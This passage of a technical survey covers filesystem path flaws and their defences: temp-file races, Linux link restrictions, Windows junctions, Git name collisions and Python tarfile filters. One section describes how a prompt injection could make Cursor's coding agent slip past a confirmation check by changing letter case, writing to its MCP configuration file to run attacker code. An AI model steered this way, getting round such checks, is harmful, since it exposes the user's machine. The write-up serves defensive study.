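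The vi flaw appeared when root edited another user's file. To save it, vi created a new file owned by root, then used the file's name to change the owner back to the user. If the user had replaced the file with a link between those two steps, vi made the user the owner of the link's target instead. Changing the owner through the file handle would have avoided this, just as changing permissions through the handle did in sendmail.

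An attacker could exploit the rpm flaw without a link because the installer wrote a script to a shared directory, gave everyone permission to change it, and then ran it as root. The script's name had a random suffix, but any user could list the directory and see it. A random name makes it harder for an attacker to create the file first but does not protect the file once it exists.

The time between rpm's two calls was about 4% of its running time, yet the attack succeeded in 85 of 100 runs on average. With vi, the corresponding interval took up to 80% of the time to save a large file, but attacks on 2 MB files succeeded only 4% of the time. A short interval is therefore weak evidence that a race is harmless. The method covers only the parts of a program that run during the test. It also misses programs, like the backup program above, that create a file under a known name without relying on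 any earlier call.

### Creating a file safely

The direct remedy is exclusive creation, which checks for the name and creates the file in a single operation. When a program calls `open` with `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL`, the kernel creates the file only if nothing has that name yet. Even a symbolic link to a nonexistent file makes the call fail. The library function `mkstemp` chooses a name, creates the file this way and returns a handle to it. The older `mktemp` returns only a name, so the program still has to create the file.

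The Linux manual's advice was "Never use mktemp()". Cowan and colleagues report that common programs, including the Apache web server, used it anyway because the safe alternatives were not available on every system. A program also has to respond correctly when a safe call fails. `mkdir` never replaces an existing name, but if esd ignored the error, it then loosened the permissions on whatever directory the attacker's link pointed to.

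Exclusive creation does not work for a file that should already exist, such as a log that a program adds to each time it runs. The program can pass `O_NOFOLLOW` for these files, but with a path such as `/tmp/app/log`, this rejects a symbolic link only at `log` and not at `app`. A 2018 flaw in systemd-tmpfiles, which manages temporary files on many Linux systems, involved links in these earlier path components. According to the CVE text reproduced by Vulners, a vulnerability search service, the flaw let local users become owners of arbitrary files. `O_NOFOLLOW` also does not reject a hard link or an ordinary file that an attacker has put at the path.

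### Why repairing programs was not enough

Each of these fixes protects one call in one program, and programmers keep writing new calls without them. In June 2026, CVELogic, which aggregates vulnerability reports, listed a flaw in the terminal program kitty. Versions before 0.47.2 checked for a symbolic link and then created the file in a separate call without `O_NOFOLLOW`. Another entry from that month describes a program that opened a log file through a link and then changed the file's owner, the same pair of calls that Wei and Pu found in vi 21 years earlier.

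In *STING*, Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger (2012) attribute the difficulty to attackers changing what a name refers to, which happens outside the program and leaves its code unchanged. Their testing tool, also called STING, watches a running program resolve names and creates a test case whenever the program uses a directory that an attacker could also write to. It found 21 previously unknown flaws in programs on Ubuntu and Fedora, two widely used versions of Linux. *Static Detection of Filesystem Vulnerabilities in Android Systems* (2024) applies a similar criterion to Android by looking for fixed paths in program code that run through a directory an attacker can modify. Someone still has to repair each program in which these tools find a flaw.

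RaceGuard was an attempt to make the kernel protect programs that had not been fixed. When a process looked up a name and found no file there, the kernel remembered the name. If the process then tried to create the file and the name was now in use, the kernel killed the process before it could open the file. In tests on four real programs, which Cowan and colleagues had slowed down to make the attack reliable, RaceGuard prevented every overwrite.

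Cowan and colleagues chose to let RaceGuard miss some attacks rather than risk killing legitimate processes by mistake. The kernel stored only seven names per process, and a shell script could fill that list by starting another program. RaceGuard also could not protect a program that opened a predictable name without looking it up first. Like the kernel detector described in the previous section, it had to infer a program's intended operation from separate calls.

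### A rule about who made the link

The rule that Linux adopted in 2012 does not require such inference. Its author, Cook (2012), in *fs: add link restrictions*, traced proposals for it back to 1996 and based his version on Openwall and grsecurity, two sets of security patches that administrators could add to the kernel themselves. The setting is called `protected_symlinks`. When it is on, a process may follow a symbolic link if at least one of these conditions holds:

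- The process runs under the account that owns the link.
- The directory that contains the link is not both sticky and writable by everyone.
- The same account owns the link and the directory.

Otherwise the kernel returns a permission error, even to root. In symbols, let f be the account of the process, l the owner of the link and d the owner of the directory, and let S be true if the directory is both sticky and writable by everyone. The kernel refuses the link exactly when

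S ∧ (l ≠ f) ∧ (l ≠ d).

Root owns `/tmp`, which is sticky and writable by everyone. If a user, Eve, puts a link at `/tmp/backup.log` and root's backup program tries to open it, then l is Eve while f and d are both root. All three parts of the formula are true, so the kernel refuses to follow the link. Suppose instead that root created the link, perhaps to keep the log on a larger disk, and another user, Ana, wants to read the log through it. The link and the directory have the same owner, so l ≠ d is false and the kernel follows the link.

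The kernel applies the rule at the moment it would follow the link, so a slow lookup gives the attacker no advantage.

A hard link has the same owner as the file it points to, so the kernel can't tell later who made the link. The companion setting, `protected_hardlinks`, therefore restricts the creation of hard links. Users may link to files they own. They may link to someone else's file only if it is an ordinary file that they can read and write and it isn't a setuid or setgid program. Root is exempt. Excluding setuid and setgid programs prevents users from keeping a vulnerable version under a second name after the administrator has upgraded it. Ubuntu's *File handling* gives another reason for the rule. If `/etc` and `/home` are on the same partition, a user could otherwise link the protected password file into their home directory, and a privileged program that guards only against symbolic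 links might then open it.

An attacker can also put an ordinary file at the expected name and wait for a program to write secrets into it. The Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/* describes two settings that Linux later added to prevent this, `protected_regular` for ordinary files and `protected_fifos` for named pipes, which processes use to exchange data. In a sticky directory that everyone can write to, these settings stop a program that asked to create a file from opening an existing one, unless that file belongs to the program's own account or the directory's owner.

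### The dispute over the default

Critics had objected for years that the rule violated POSIX, the standard for Unix systems, and might break unknown applications. Cook replied that POSIX had not considered this situation and that nobody had found an application that relied on following such links. Critics also argued that programs should use `mkstemp`. Cook agreed, but said that programmers keep failing to do so and that the kernel could block the whole class of attacks at once. Supporters disagreed about where the code belonged. Reviewers of the core filesystem code wanted it in a security module, and reviewers of the security modules wanted it in the core. Cook had offered a version for the core in November 2011.

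Linux 3.6 came out in autumn 2012 with both settings on. Within days, a user reported that the new rule had broken his scripts. In *Linux 3.6*, the kernel developer Cox (2012) called for turning it off in the next update. LWN's *Questioning link restrictions* (2012) reported that Cook thought the benefits far outweighed the pain, while Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, expected more complaints.

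Another complaint came on 25 October from the developer of AFD, a file-distribution program that the hard-link rule had broken. The next day, Torvalds (2012), in *Enabling hardlink restrictions to the Linux VFS in 3.6 by default*, announced that he had turned both settings off. "We do not cause regressions that people notice in the kernel", he wrote. Distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, could still turn the settings on.

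Debian did so within a week, through Hutchings's (2012) patch, *fs: Enable link security restrictions by default*, which Gentoo also carried. Ubuntu had restricted hard links since version 10.10, released in 2010, and its current documentation describes both rules as in force. When Fedora's developers debated the setting, Cook (2013) wrote in *Is there a reason we do not turn on the file system hardlink/symlink protection in Rawhide?* that it had "stopped quite a few exploits cold" on Ubuntu, but he gave no count. His opponent preferred to give programs a private `/tmp`, which also breaks some software but is easier for users to understand than a hidden exception to file permissions.

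In 2018, keepalived, a program that keeps network services available when a server fails, still wrote to a fixed name in `/tmp` without checking for links. According to the CVE text on Vulners, the flaw affects only systems where `protected_symlinks` is off. With the setting on, the same mistake no longer let a user overwrite someone else's files.

### What the Linux rule leaves open

The rule applies only in sticky directories that everyone can write to, so it would not have prevented the xterm attack, in which the link was usually in the attacker's home directory. In Cook's code, the rule also applies only when the link is the last component of the path. If Eve creates a link at `/tmp/app`, a root program that opens `/tmp/app/log` will still follow it. Even when the rule refuses a link, Eve can stop the backup program from writing its log by occupying the name.

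Like `safe-open`, the rule does not protect a coding agent from links in a downloaded project, even if the project is in `/tmp`, because those links belong to the account the agent runs under.

### Junctions on Windows

On Windows, the equivalent problem mostly involves junctions, which redirect one folder to another. Ordinary users can create junctions to any folder, but creating a symbolic link requires administrator rights or developer mode. Microsoft's *RedirectionGuard* (2025) gives the example of a service that stores temporary data in `C:\MyService` and later deletes the folder's contents as SYSTEM, the operating system's own account. If a user replaces that folder with a junction to the Windows system folder, the service deletes system files instead.

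Microsoft had largely stopped the abuse of hard links by requiring a link's creator to have permission to change the target file's attributes. A similar requirement for junctions would have broken too many legitimate uses, so Redirection Guard restricts which junctions a process may follow. When someone creates or changes a junction, Windows records their privilege level in a place that only administrators can alter. A process with the guard turned on refuses to follow any junction made by an account without administrator rights. It still follows junctions that have no record, because they predate the feature.

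| | `protected_symlinks` | Redirection Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive fact | Which account owns the link | Whether an administrator made the junction |
| Processes covered | All, if the setting is on | Those that opt in |
| Where it applies | Last component, in sticky directories everyone can write to | Junctions anywhere on a local path |
| Links from before the feature | Same rule | Always followed |

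The two rules differ for software that runs under its user's own account. An agent harness that opted in to Redirection Guard would refuse to follow junctions created without administrator rights, whether by a downloaded project or deliberately by the user.

Microsoft published 42 CVEs for path redirection in 2024, and 32 of them relied on junctions created by an attacker. In the other 10, the attacker controlled the whole path, could escape a folder with `..`, or exploited a service that was temporarily acting as the attacker's account. The guard doesn't cover those cases, so it could have blocked at most 76% of the flaws, and only if every affected service had enabled it.

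Adoption has been gradual. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Microsoft announced the feature in 2020. When Unit 42 first examined it, several services used it only to log suspicious junctions, not block them. By June 2025, three of the services with the most redirection flaws had turned it on in test versions of Windows: the User Profile Service, the AppX Deployment Service and the Installer Service. Other developers can use it too. Inno Setup, a widely used tool for building installers, supports it on Windows 11 and on version 22H2 of Windows 10, according to its page on *RedirectionGuard*.

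Microsoft also uses the guard to fix individual flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-21420* shows that Microsoft fixed a junction flaw in Disk Cleanup by making the program turn on the guard when it starts, and stop if it can't. This protects all of the program's file operations, so its programmers don't have to find every unsafe call.

Microsoft calls redirection "once the second most common source" of its Windows security cases but gives no figure for the change, so it is unclear how much the guard has reduced the overall number of flaws. New link-following flaws continue to appear. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-41091* (2026) describes one in Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of exploited flaws in May 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42989* (2026) describes another in Winlogon, the component that handles logins, and Positive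 Technologies' *PT-2026-58163* (2026) describes one in a Windows networking service. The official one-sentence descriptions of these three flaws do not specify the type of link or whether the component had turned on Redirection Guard, so the flaws are not evidence that the guard failed.

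## Different names for the same file: Git on case-insensitive filesystems

The attacks on temporary files and junctions relied on links, but a program can also reach the wrong file without one, because many filesystems accept several spellings of the same name. On a Mac with default settings, `Report.txt` and `report.txt` open the same file, but on most Linux systems they are two files. A program that protects a file by recognising its name can therefore fail if it misses one of the spellings. The developers of the version control system Git have been fixing flaws of this kind since 2014, and in 2025 a researcher found one in the coding agent Cursor.

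### How a filesystem compares names

Linux filesystems traditionally compare names byte by byte. The usual filesystems on Windows and macOS ignore differences in case and some other variations when comparing names, though they preserve the case the user typed.

| Variation | Harmless example | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter case | `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` | Windows and macOS, by default |
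| Unicode normalization | `ä` as one character, or as `a` plus a separate umlaut | macOS |
| Ignored characters | A name with or without an invisible joining character | HFS+, Apple's older filesystem |
| Short names | `PROGRA~1` for `Program Files` | Windows |
| Trailing dots | `notes.txt.` for `notes.txt` | Windows |
| Stream suffixes | A name with or without a suffix that selects the file's ordinary contents | NTFS, the Windows filesystem |

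Short names date from when Windows programs could handle only file names of up to eight characters plus a three-letter extension. Stream suffixes exist because NTFS can store several streams of data in one file.

Ignoring case takes more than converting both names to small letters. As Basu, Sampson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Unsafe at Any Copy*, the filesystem looks up each character in a table, a step known as case folding, and then normalizes the result so that different encodings of a character match. Write n_D(s) for the form that directory D produces from the name s. Two names a and b are equivalent in D exactly when

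n_D(a) = n_D(b).

A program that compares the strings itself uses its own function in place of n_D, and its answer is reliable only if the two functions agree. Basu and colleagues give the example of two temperature files, `temp_200K`, which ends in the Unicode kelvin sign, and `temp_200k`, which ends in an ordinary letter. NTFS and Apple's current filesystem, APFS, treat these as the same name. ZFS, a filesystem used on some Unix servers, treats them as different even when it is set to ignore case, so no comparison of the strings alone can be right on all three filesystems.

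Case folding turns both `FLOSS` and `floß` into `floss`, so a case-insensitive directory may keep only one of three files with these names. A program that only lowercases names would miss part of this collision, because lowercasing leaves `floß` unchanged.

Applying one case rule to a whole computer isn't enough either. Since 2019, the common Linux filesystem ext4 has been able to ignore case in some directories and not in others, so each component of a path may follow a different rule. Linus Torvalds had objected that such features often cause "actual and very subtle security issues".

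### Git's protected directory

Git stores a project and its history in a repository. Cloning a repository copies it to another machine, and a checkout then writes the project's files to disk. Git keeps its own data in a directory called `.git`, including its configuration and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. In an announcement reproduced in *Git Case-Insensitive File Systems Vulnerability* (2014), Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, explained that a project's history is not allowed to contain files in that directory. Otherwise, the owner of a malicious repository could install hooks on the machine of anyone who downloaded it.

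Until December 2014, Git enforced this rule by looking for the exact name `.git`. A project written on Linux could therefore contain a directory called `.Git`, which Linux treats as a different name. On Windows or a Mac, a checkout would write that directory's files into the real `.git`. The Windows short name for `.git` had the same effect, as did a spelling with invisible characters on HFS+. This flaw, CVE-2014-9390, also affected Mercurial, another version control system, and several independent implementations of Git, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2014-9390*. All of these programs compared the name as a string.

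Hamano (2014) describes the repair in *Git v2.2.1 (and updates to older maintenance tracks)*. Git now rejects `.git` in any mix of upper and lower case. On the affected systems it also rejects the short name and the spellings with ignored characters, and users on other systems can turn these checks on. Git recognises those spellings with one function that imitates the rules of HFS+ and another that imitates those of NTFS.

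Linux servers needed protection too, because they pass projects on to Windows and macOS users. According to the release notes, Git's integrity checker looks for the dangerous names on every platform, but a server rejects incoming projects that contain them only if its administrator has turned on a setting. Ubuntu's *Errors in handling case-sensitive directories allow for remote code execution on pull* includes update notes warning that most of the new protections were off until the user enabled them.

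Imitating a filesystem works only if the programmer knows all its rules. GitHub's *Multiple Git vulnerabilities in 2.24 and older* lists five more Windows-specific flaws from 2019 that could let an untrusted repository run code during cloning. One of them, CVE-2019-1352, arose because Git did not account for stream suffixes. It could also affect other systems with a mounted NTFS volume.

### A directory that became a link

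The next flaw, CVE-2021-21300, did not require a name resembling `.git`. A Git project may contain symbolic links, and Git must avoid writing files through them. Before it writes `Docs/intro.txt`, for example, it checks that `Docs` is a real directory. To save time, it caches the last path that passed this check.

Suppose a project contains a directory called `Docs` and a symbolic link called `docs`. A case-sensitive filesystem treats these as separate entries, but on a case-insensitive one, a checkout could go as follows.

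| Git's action | What is on disk | What Git remembers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes `Docs/intro.txt` | A directory | `Docs` is a directory |
| Postpones `Docs/large.bin` | A directory | `Docs` is a directory |
| Writes the link `docs` | The link, in place of the directory | `Docs` is a directory |
| Writes `Docs/large.bin` | A new file wherever the link leads | `Docs` is a directory |

Git normally writes files in sorted order, so it finishes with a directory before a colliding link replaces it. The commit message for the fix, Git's *checkout*, identifies two features that break this order. One is delayed checkout, which postpones files that another program has to prepare. Git LFS, an extension that downloads large files separately, uses delayed checkout. If the link led into `.git`, the postponed file could be a hook, which Git would then run. GitHub's *Git clone vulnerability announced*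 states that the flaw affected version 2.15 and later. According to OSV's *CVE-2021-21300* (2021), Git for Windows sets up Git LFS by default, so it was vulnerable as installed.

The 2014 checks did not help because they examined one name at a time. `Docs` and `docs` are each acceptable names, and they are dangerous only when both are in the same directory. The flaw is also a TOCTTOU race without a second process. Git itself replaced the directory between the check and the use, following the contents of a repository that an attacker had prepared, so the attacker didn't need good timing.

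Git now discards the stored result whenever it removes a directory. It doesn't check whether that directory was the one it remembered, because two paths to the same directory may differ in letter case or Unicode form. Git's developers also considered turning off the stored result when files arrive out of order, or sorting the files first, but both would have slowed Git down and left it exposed if a later feature also changed the order. Git's *Sync with 2.29.3* lists two related changes, which discard the result after Git has run another command and before it starts to update the files.

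### The same collision through submodules

A Git project can contain other repositories, called submodules, and a recursive clone fetches them too. In May 2024, GitHub's *Securing Git* (2024) announced CVE-2024-32002, a vulnerability rated critical that affected recursive clones on Windows and macOS. A malicious project again contained a directory and a symbolic link whose names differed only in case, so Git could create only one of them. As a result, Git could write a submodule's files into a `.git` directory. NVD's *CVE-2024-32002* (2024) notes that these files could include a hook, which ran during the clone, before the user could look at the code.

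The 2021 fix kept Git's record of directories up to date while Git wrote ordinary files. But Git fetches a submodule by starting another clone at the submodule's path, and it would follow a link on that path. The collision was the same, but the write happened in code that the 2021 fix had not changed.

Git's *Sync with 2.44.1* lists changes that address the collision by forbidding symbolic links in submodule paths and keeping the directory when a link collides with it. In *submodule*, Schindelin also added a check that every component of a submodule path is a directory. He wrote that links there should already have been impossible, but that "many CVEs in the past" had shown what attackers could do with them.

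In November 2026, Git's maintainers fixed another case in which Git checked one name and wrote to a different one. *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an extremely long path could pass the safety checks in full, but Git then stored its length incorrectly and used only part of it. An attacker could use this to replace a submodule's `.git` file with a symbolic link. The flaw, CVE-2026-111760, came from Git's own arithmetic, not from a filesystem's rules about names. The fix rejects such paths before Git can shorten them. According to CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans Git* (2026), the developers believe that an attack again requires a recursive clone.

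### Collisions when files are copied

Git is one of many programs that move files between filesystems. Basu and colleagues tested what other such programs do when two names distinct at the source become equivalent at the destination. On a case-sensitive filesystem, they generated directories containing colliding pairs of files, directories, symbolic links, hard links and other special files. Some collisions were at the top level and others one level down. Because programs copy files in different orders, they tested each pair in both orders.

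They then copied everything to a case-insensitive filesystem and logged the system calls. They identified each file by its device and inode numbers as well as its name. They counted a collision when a program created a file under one name and later used the same file under another, or when it deleted the earlier file and put the later one in its place. Finally, they compared the contents and permissions of the result with both originals.

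They tested the Linux tools tar, zip, cp and rsync, and the file-synchronisation service Dropbox. They ran cp both on a whole directory and with a wildcard that listed the directory's contents item by item.

| Program | Two files | A link to a file, then a file | Two directories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tar | Deletes the earlier file | Deletes the link | Merges them |
| zip | Asks the user | Asks the user | Merges them |
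| cp, whole directory | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| cp, wildcard | Overwrites the earlier file | Overwrites the file the link leads to | Merges them |
| rsync | Overwrites the earlier file | Overwrites the link | Merges them |
| Dropbox | Renames one | Renames one | Renames one |

Only refusing or renaming colliding files reliably avoided damage. Dropbox renames them even on a case-sensitive filesystem, because they may later reach one that ignores case. Merging two directories is risky because the result can take its permissions from either. If an attacker's directory is open to everyone and collides with a private one, the private files may become readable by everyone. zip also crashed or hung when a directory collided with a link to a directory.

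To see how often software relies on these tools, Basu and colleagues searched the scripts in 4,752 Debian packages. They found 781 uses of the Linux tools, and 538 of those used the form of cp that refuses collisions. Those scripts are unlikely to lose files silently, though they may stop with an error. The count doesn't include cases where a compiled program runs the tools.

An attacker can cause a collision without write access to the destination. They only need to be able to add a file at the source, for example to an archive or a shared folder that someone else will copy. In a case study of rsync, one of two colliding directories contained a link, and the other contained a subdirectory with the same name. rsync followed the link and wrote a confidential file to a location the attacker had chosen. It used `O_NOFOLLOW` and calls that start from a directory handle, both of which can prevent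 this, but it did not apply them correctly. It relied on each source directory having its own directory at the destination, so it treated the link as a directory it had created.

Basu and colleagues also studied dpkg, which installs software on Debian. dpkg keeps a list of installed files so that one package can't overwrite another's, but its name comparison is case-sensitive. In 74,688 packages, they found 12,237 filenames that would collide on a case-insensitive filesystem. dpkg's maintainers responded by warning users not to install packages on such filesystems, and rsync's maintainers gave similar advice. Basu and colleagues doubted that rsync's many individual users would follow it.

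### The same comparison in a coding agent

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks the user before the agent changes certain configuration files. One of them, `.cursor/mcp.json`, lists servers that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. Because Cursor starts these servers, anyone who can edit the file can make Cursor run a program of their choice.

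Brett Gustafson, a researcher at the security company Lakera, discovered the flaw. Lakera explains that Cursor checked whether the requested path exactly matched an entry in its list of protected names. If the model used different capitals, Cursor treated the path as an ordinary new file and did not ask for confirmation. Windows or macOS then wrote to the protected file. A path with a redundant component had the same result. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) lists versions 1.6.23 and earlier as affected, and describes how an attacker could use a prompt injection to make the model write to the file. The US cybersecurity agency's October 2025 assessment recorded no known exploitation.

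Git's developers had corrected nearly the same mistake eleven years earlier, but in Cursor a model chooses the path. An attacker can supply text that persuades the model to write a file with a misleading name, instead of supplying the file itself. This makes the check more important, because it had to protect the user's configuration from the model's request. A model could also vary the spelling by accident, although neither Lakera nor MITRE reports such a case.

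Cursor 1.7 simplified the paths and ignored letter case when it compared them. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025) describes a similar flaw in how Cursor's separate command-line agent protected its own settings. In November 2025, GCVE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025) reported that an attacker could still get past the editor's protection through "various NTFS path quirks" in versions up to 1.7.44, which version 2.0 fixed. Git's 2014 release had dealt with letter case and Windows short names together, but Cursor's developers needed a second release to handle the NTFS quirks.

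### Defences against equivalent names

Git and Cursor both began with a blocklist, which protects the names on it and allows everything else. If the check misses an equivalent spelling of a protected name, it allows the operation. The developers of both products changed their programs to recognize more spellings, and later had to add others. With a list of permitted names, the same oversight would only block a harmless request, though such a check can still fail in other ways, for instance if it compares only the beginning of a path.

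Refusing ambiguous names has worked better. Git rejects both `.Git` and `.git` everywhere, so it doesn't have to determine whether they are equivalent in a particular directory. This may block a few harmless projects, but hardly anyone needs a directory called `.Git`. Refusal causes more problems when the rule covers something people use. After Git began to reject links in submodule paths, Zeitlin (2025), in *Would it be possible to add an option to disable validating submodule*, asked for a way to allow them in repositories he trusted. Prein, in *submodule*, objected that Git now aborted some operations, such as displaying changes, when it could have skipped the affected submodule. The 2024 release also broke cloning for projects that use Git LFS, so users had to fetch their large files with a separate command.

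A program can compare file identities instead of the spelling of their names. In *clone*, Nguyễn added a warning to Git for projects whose files collide. If Git is about to write a new path during a clone and finds that it has already written a file there, the filesystem must treat the two names as equivalent, whatever rule it applies. Git confirms this with inode numbers and compares names only where those numbers are unreliable. Comparing inodes also detects hard links, which canonicalization cannot do. But the warning doesn't prevent collisions, and a file that doesn't exist yet has no inode to compare. This limits the method's use for Cursor, where an attacker could create a missing configuration file as well as change an existing one. A harness would also have to compare the directory that will contain the file, and if that directory is missing too, it can compare only names.

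The remaining option is to let the filesystem decide at the moment of use. In the 2021 flaw, Git did check with the filesystem whether `Docs` was a directory, but it relied on the result after it had become outdated. Exclusive creation, the remedy for temporary files, leaves no gap between check and use. The kernel applies the directory's own rules, so creating the file fails if any equivalent name exists. For programs that need to replace existing files, Basu and colleagues proposed a new option for `open`. A program opening `notes.txt` could then overwrite an existing `notes.txt`, but would get an error if the existing file were called `Notes.txt`.

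## Archives that unpack outside their folder: Python's tarfile

Unpacking an archive can overwrite a file when two names collide, and it can also put a file in the wrong folder without any collision. A tar archive is a series of entries, each with a path, metadata such as permissions, and either a file's contents or, for a link, the path it points to. Whoever made the archive chose all of these paths, but the tool writes with the access rights of the person unpacking it, who chooses only the destination folder.

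Suppose Ana unpacks an archive into `/home/ana/unpacked` with a tool that checks nothing.

| Entry | Inside the folder, judging by the text? | Where the tool writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `photos/cat.jpg` | Yes | `/home/ana/unpacked/photos/cat.jpg` |
| `../notes.txt` | No | `/home/ana/notes.txt` |
| `/srv/shared/notes.txt` | No | `/srv/shared/notes.txt` |
| `latest`, a symbolic link to `/srv/shared` | Yes | `/home/ana/unpacked/latest` |
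| `latest/notes.txt` | Yes | `/srv/shared/notes.txt` |

A check on the text of each path catches the second and third entries but misses the last one, which has no `..` or leading slash. A check on where the path resolves catches that entry too, because it follows the link `latest` to a location outside the folder. A text check that refuses every `..` also rejects `photos/../notes.txt`, which the resolution check would accept because the file would stay in the folder.

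Resolving the paths helps only if the tool does it at the right moment. Let rᵢ(p) be the place that path p leads to once the tool has unpacked the first i entries, and let D be the destination folder. The tool has to make sure that

rᵢ(pᵢ₊₁) lies in D, for every entry i + 1.

Checking the whole archive in advance tests r₀ instead. At that point `latest` doesn't exist yet, so `latest/notes.txt` appears to lead into Ana's folder.

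### A matter for the documentation

GCVE (2001) records a flaw of this kind in GNU tar, the standard Linux tool. In August 2007, a contributor to Python's developer mailing list reported the same problem in tarfile, Python's standard module for tar archives. Löwis (2007), in *tarfile and directory traversal vulnerability*, replied that he did not see a bug. He asked why tarfile would be wrong to overwrite the password file if root unpacked an archive that instructed it to. Another participant in the thread argued that this behavior contradicted tarfile's documentation, which said that files were extracted to the current directory or one the caller named. Löwis accepted that GNU tar had been at fault, because it is not supposed to write outside its working directory, but maintained that tarfile did what it was supposed to do.

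The module's maintainer, Gustäbel, at first agreed with the report. He opened a security ticket, *tarfile insecure pathname extraction* (Gustäbel, 2007), with a patch attached, noting that tarfile checked neither the names of entries nor the targets of links. Two days later he concluded that the module "does nothing wrong" because it followed the POSIX rules for archives and path names. He reclassified the ticket from "security" to "behavior" and added a warning to the documentation against extracting archives from untrusted sources. The flaw still received the identifier CVE-2007-4559. When other developers raised it in 2014, Gustäbel (2014) again pointed to the warning.

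### How many callers ignored the warning

In 2022, Kasimir Schulz of the security company Trellix came across the flaw while working on something else. Trellix's *Open-Source Intelligence to Understand the Scope of N-Day Vulnerabilities* describes how the company estimated its spread. Researchers downloaded 257 projects that import tarfile from the code-hosting site GitHub and read through 175 of them. In 61%, the code extracted archives without checking the entries first. An automated scan of all 257 gave 65%. GitHub then supplied a list of 588,840 projects that import the module, and

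0.61 × 588,840 ≈ 359,000,

which Trellix reported as over 350,000 vulnerable projects.

With a sample of 175, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 317,000 to 402,000, and the sample came from GitHub's search results, which may not be representative. The estimate also includes programs that only unpack archives they made themselves, where a missing check does no harm. It is therefore better evidence of how programmers call the function than of how many projects a stranger could attack. Most callers had done nothing about the warning, which had been in the documentation for 15 years.

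Trellix tried to fix the projects that called `tarfile`, and by January 2023 it had sent automated patches to more than 61,000 of them. Each patch still needed a maintainer's approval. In *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, a 2023 discussion among Python developers, one developer complained that the patch he received had "silly bugs". Another said that the Pygments project rejected its patch because the code had no bearing on security, then received the same patch again.

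### Three filters and a new default

That discussion led to a change in tarfile itself. In *PEP 706*, a formal proposal to change Python, Viktorin (2023) argued that warnings in documentation are not enough and that a dangerous operation should look dangerous. `extractall()`, the function most people use, looks harmless in a code review, and the warning in its documentation doesn't tell callers what to inspect. To check an archive in advance, they would have to work out how each entry changes the disk for later ones, which Viktorin thought was unreasonable to expect.

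PEP 706 adds a filter, a function that tarfile calls on each entry just before extracting it. The filter can examine the disk's state at that moment (rᵢ in the formula above), so an exact trial run is impossible without writing files. Python supplies three filters.

| Filter | Paths | Links | Metadata and special files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `fully_trusted` | Uses them as written | Creates them all | Keeps everything |
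| `tar` | Removes slashes at the front; refuses paths that are still absolute or that resolve outside the folder | Doesn't check where they point | Removes the setuid, setgid and sticky bits, and write permission for other users |
| `data` | As `tar` | Also refuses links to absolute paths or to places outside the folder | Also ignores the recorded owner and refuses device files and pipes |

The `tar` filter would let the archive in the example create the link `latest`, then block it from writing `latest/notes.txt` through that link. The `data` filter blocks the link itself, which matters even if the archive writes nothing through it, because another program may follow the link later. Viktorin's example is an archive that exposes a password file by linking to it from a public place.

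Full backups need some features that `data` forbids, such as symbolic links to system configuration, so no single setting suits every archive. Gustäbel had proposed a separate class called `SafeTarFile`. Viktorin rejected this because the name implied too much safety, and because programmers who didn't know about the danger would keep using the old class. Python 3.12 and 3.13 therefore kept `fully_trusted` as the default but warned callers who hadn't chosen a filter. Python 3.14 made `data` the default in October 2025, 18 years after the first report.

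The developers also added the filters to older versions of Python, and Viktorin planned for versions that still lacked them. A program can choose a filter by setting an attribute on the archive object, but the attribute doesn't accept the short name `'data'`, because an old version of Python would store that text and ignore it, leaving the program unprotected without raising an error. If the program instead refers to the filter function, an old version stops with an error because the function doesn't exist.

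### When the check and the extraction disagree

In June 2025, Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* described four ways around the filters and a fifth flaw in how tarfile handled files the filters rejected. The critical one, CVE-2025-4517, let an archive write files anywhere the user could, even with the `data` filter. NVD's *CVE-2025-4517 Detail* adds that it also affected anyone who relied on the new default in Python 3.14, which was then in testing.

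GCVE (2025) lists the cause as a "realpath overflow". The filter used `realpath`, Python's function for canonicalizing a path, to find where an entry would go. Following links can make a path longer, and operating systems limit path length. When `realpath` reached that limit, it stopped following links, added the remaining components as plain text and reported no error. The filter then approved a path that Python had only partly resolved. During extraction, the kernel received the original, shorter path and followed every link in it. The fix made `realpath` report such errors to the filter, so that tarfile refuses the entry. A check fails open when it approves a path it could not fully resolve, and a coding agent has since had a flaw of this kind.

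Other flaws in the filters followed in 2026. *tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory* (Ulbrych, 2026) describes CVE-2026-11940, which remained because the fix for another of the 2025 flaws was incomplete. When tarfile could not create a hard link to a symbolic link, it copied the symbolic link instead. The filter had checked the link in its original, deeper folder, but tarfile put the copy higher up. A relative link starts from the folder that contains it, so a target such as `../../shared` can be inside the destination when the link is in a deep folder but outside it when the link is in a shallow one.

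*CPython* (Coopersmith, 2026), a notice forwarded to a security mailing list in August, describes a problem with paths that leave the destination folder and return to it, such as `../other/../unpacked/notes.txt`. The filter correctly determined that the file would end up inside the destination. But tarfile created the intermediate folders from the path as written, which left an empty folder called `other` outside it.

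| Flaw | What the filter checked | What tarfile then did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-4517 | A partly resolved path | Wrote through links that the filter hadn't followed |
| CVE-2025-4435 | The entry, which it refused | Extracted it anyway, if the caller had asked to skip errors |
| CVE-2026-11940 | A link in its original place | Recreated the link in a shallower folder |
| CVE-2026-19672 | Where the file would end up | Created folders from the path as written |
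| CVE-2026-4360 | The metadata, from which it removed the owner | Kept the recorded owner for hard links |

In each case, tarfile acted on something other than what the filter had checked. No second process had to interfere, so these flaws are not races in the usual sense. Three of them, CVE-2025-4517, CVE-2026-11940 and CVE-2026-19672, were possible because the filter and the extraction code resolved paths separately. Container software has since turned to beneath-resolution, in which the kernel blocks any step outside the folder during the same path walk that opens the file.

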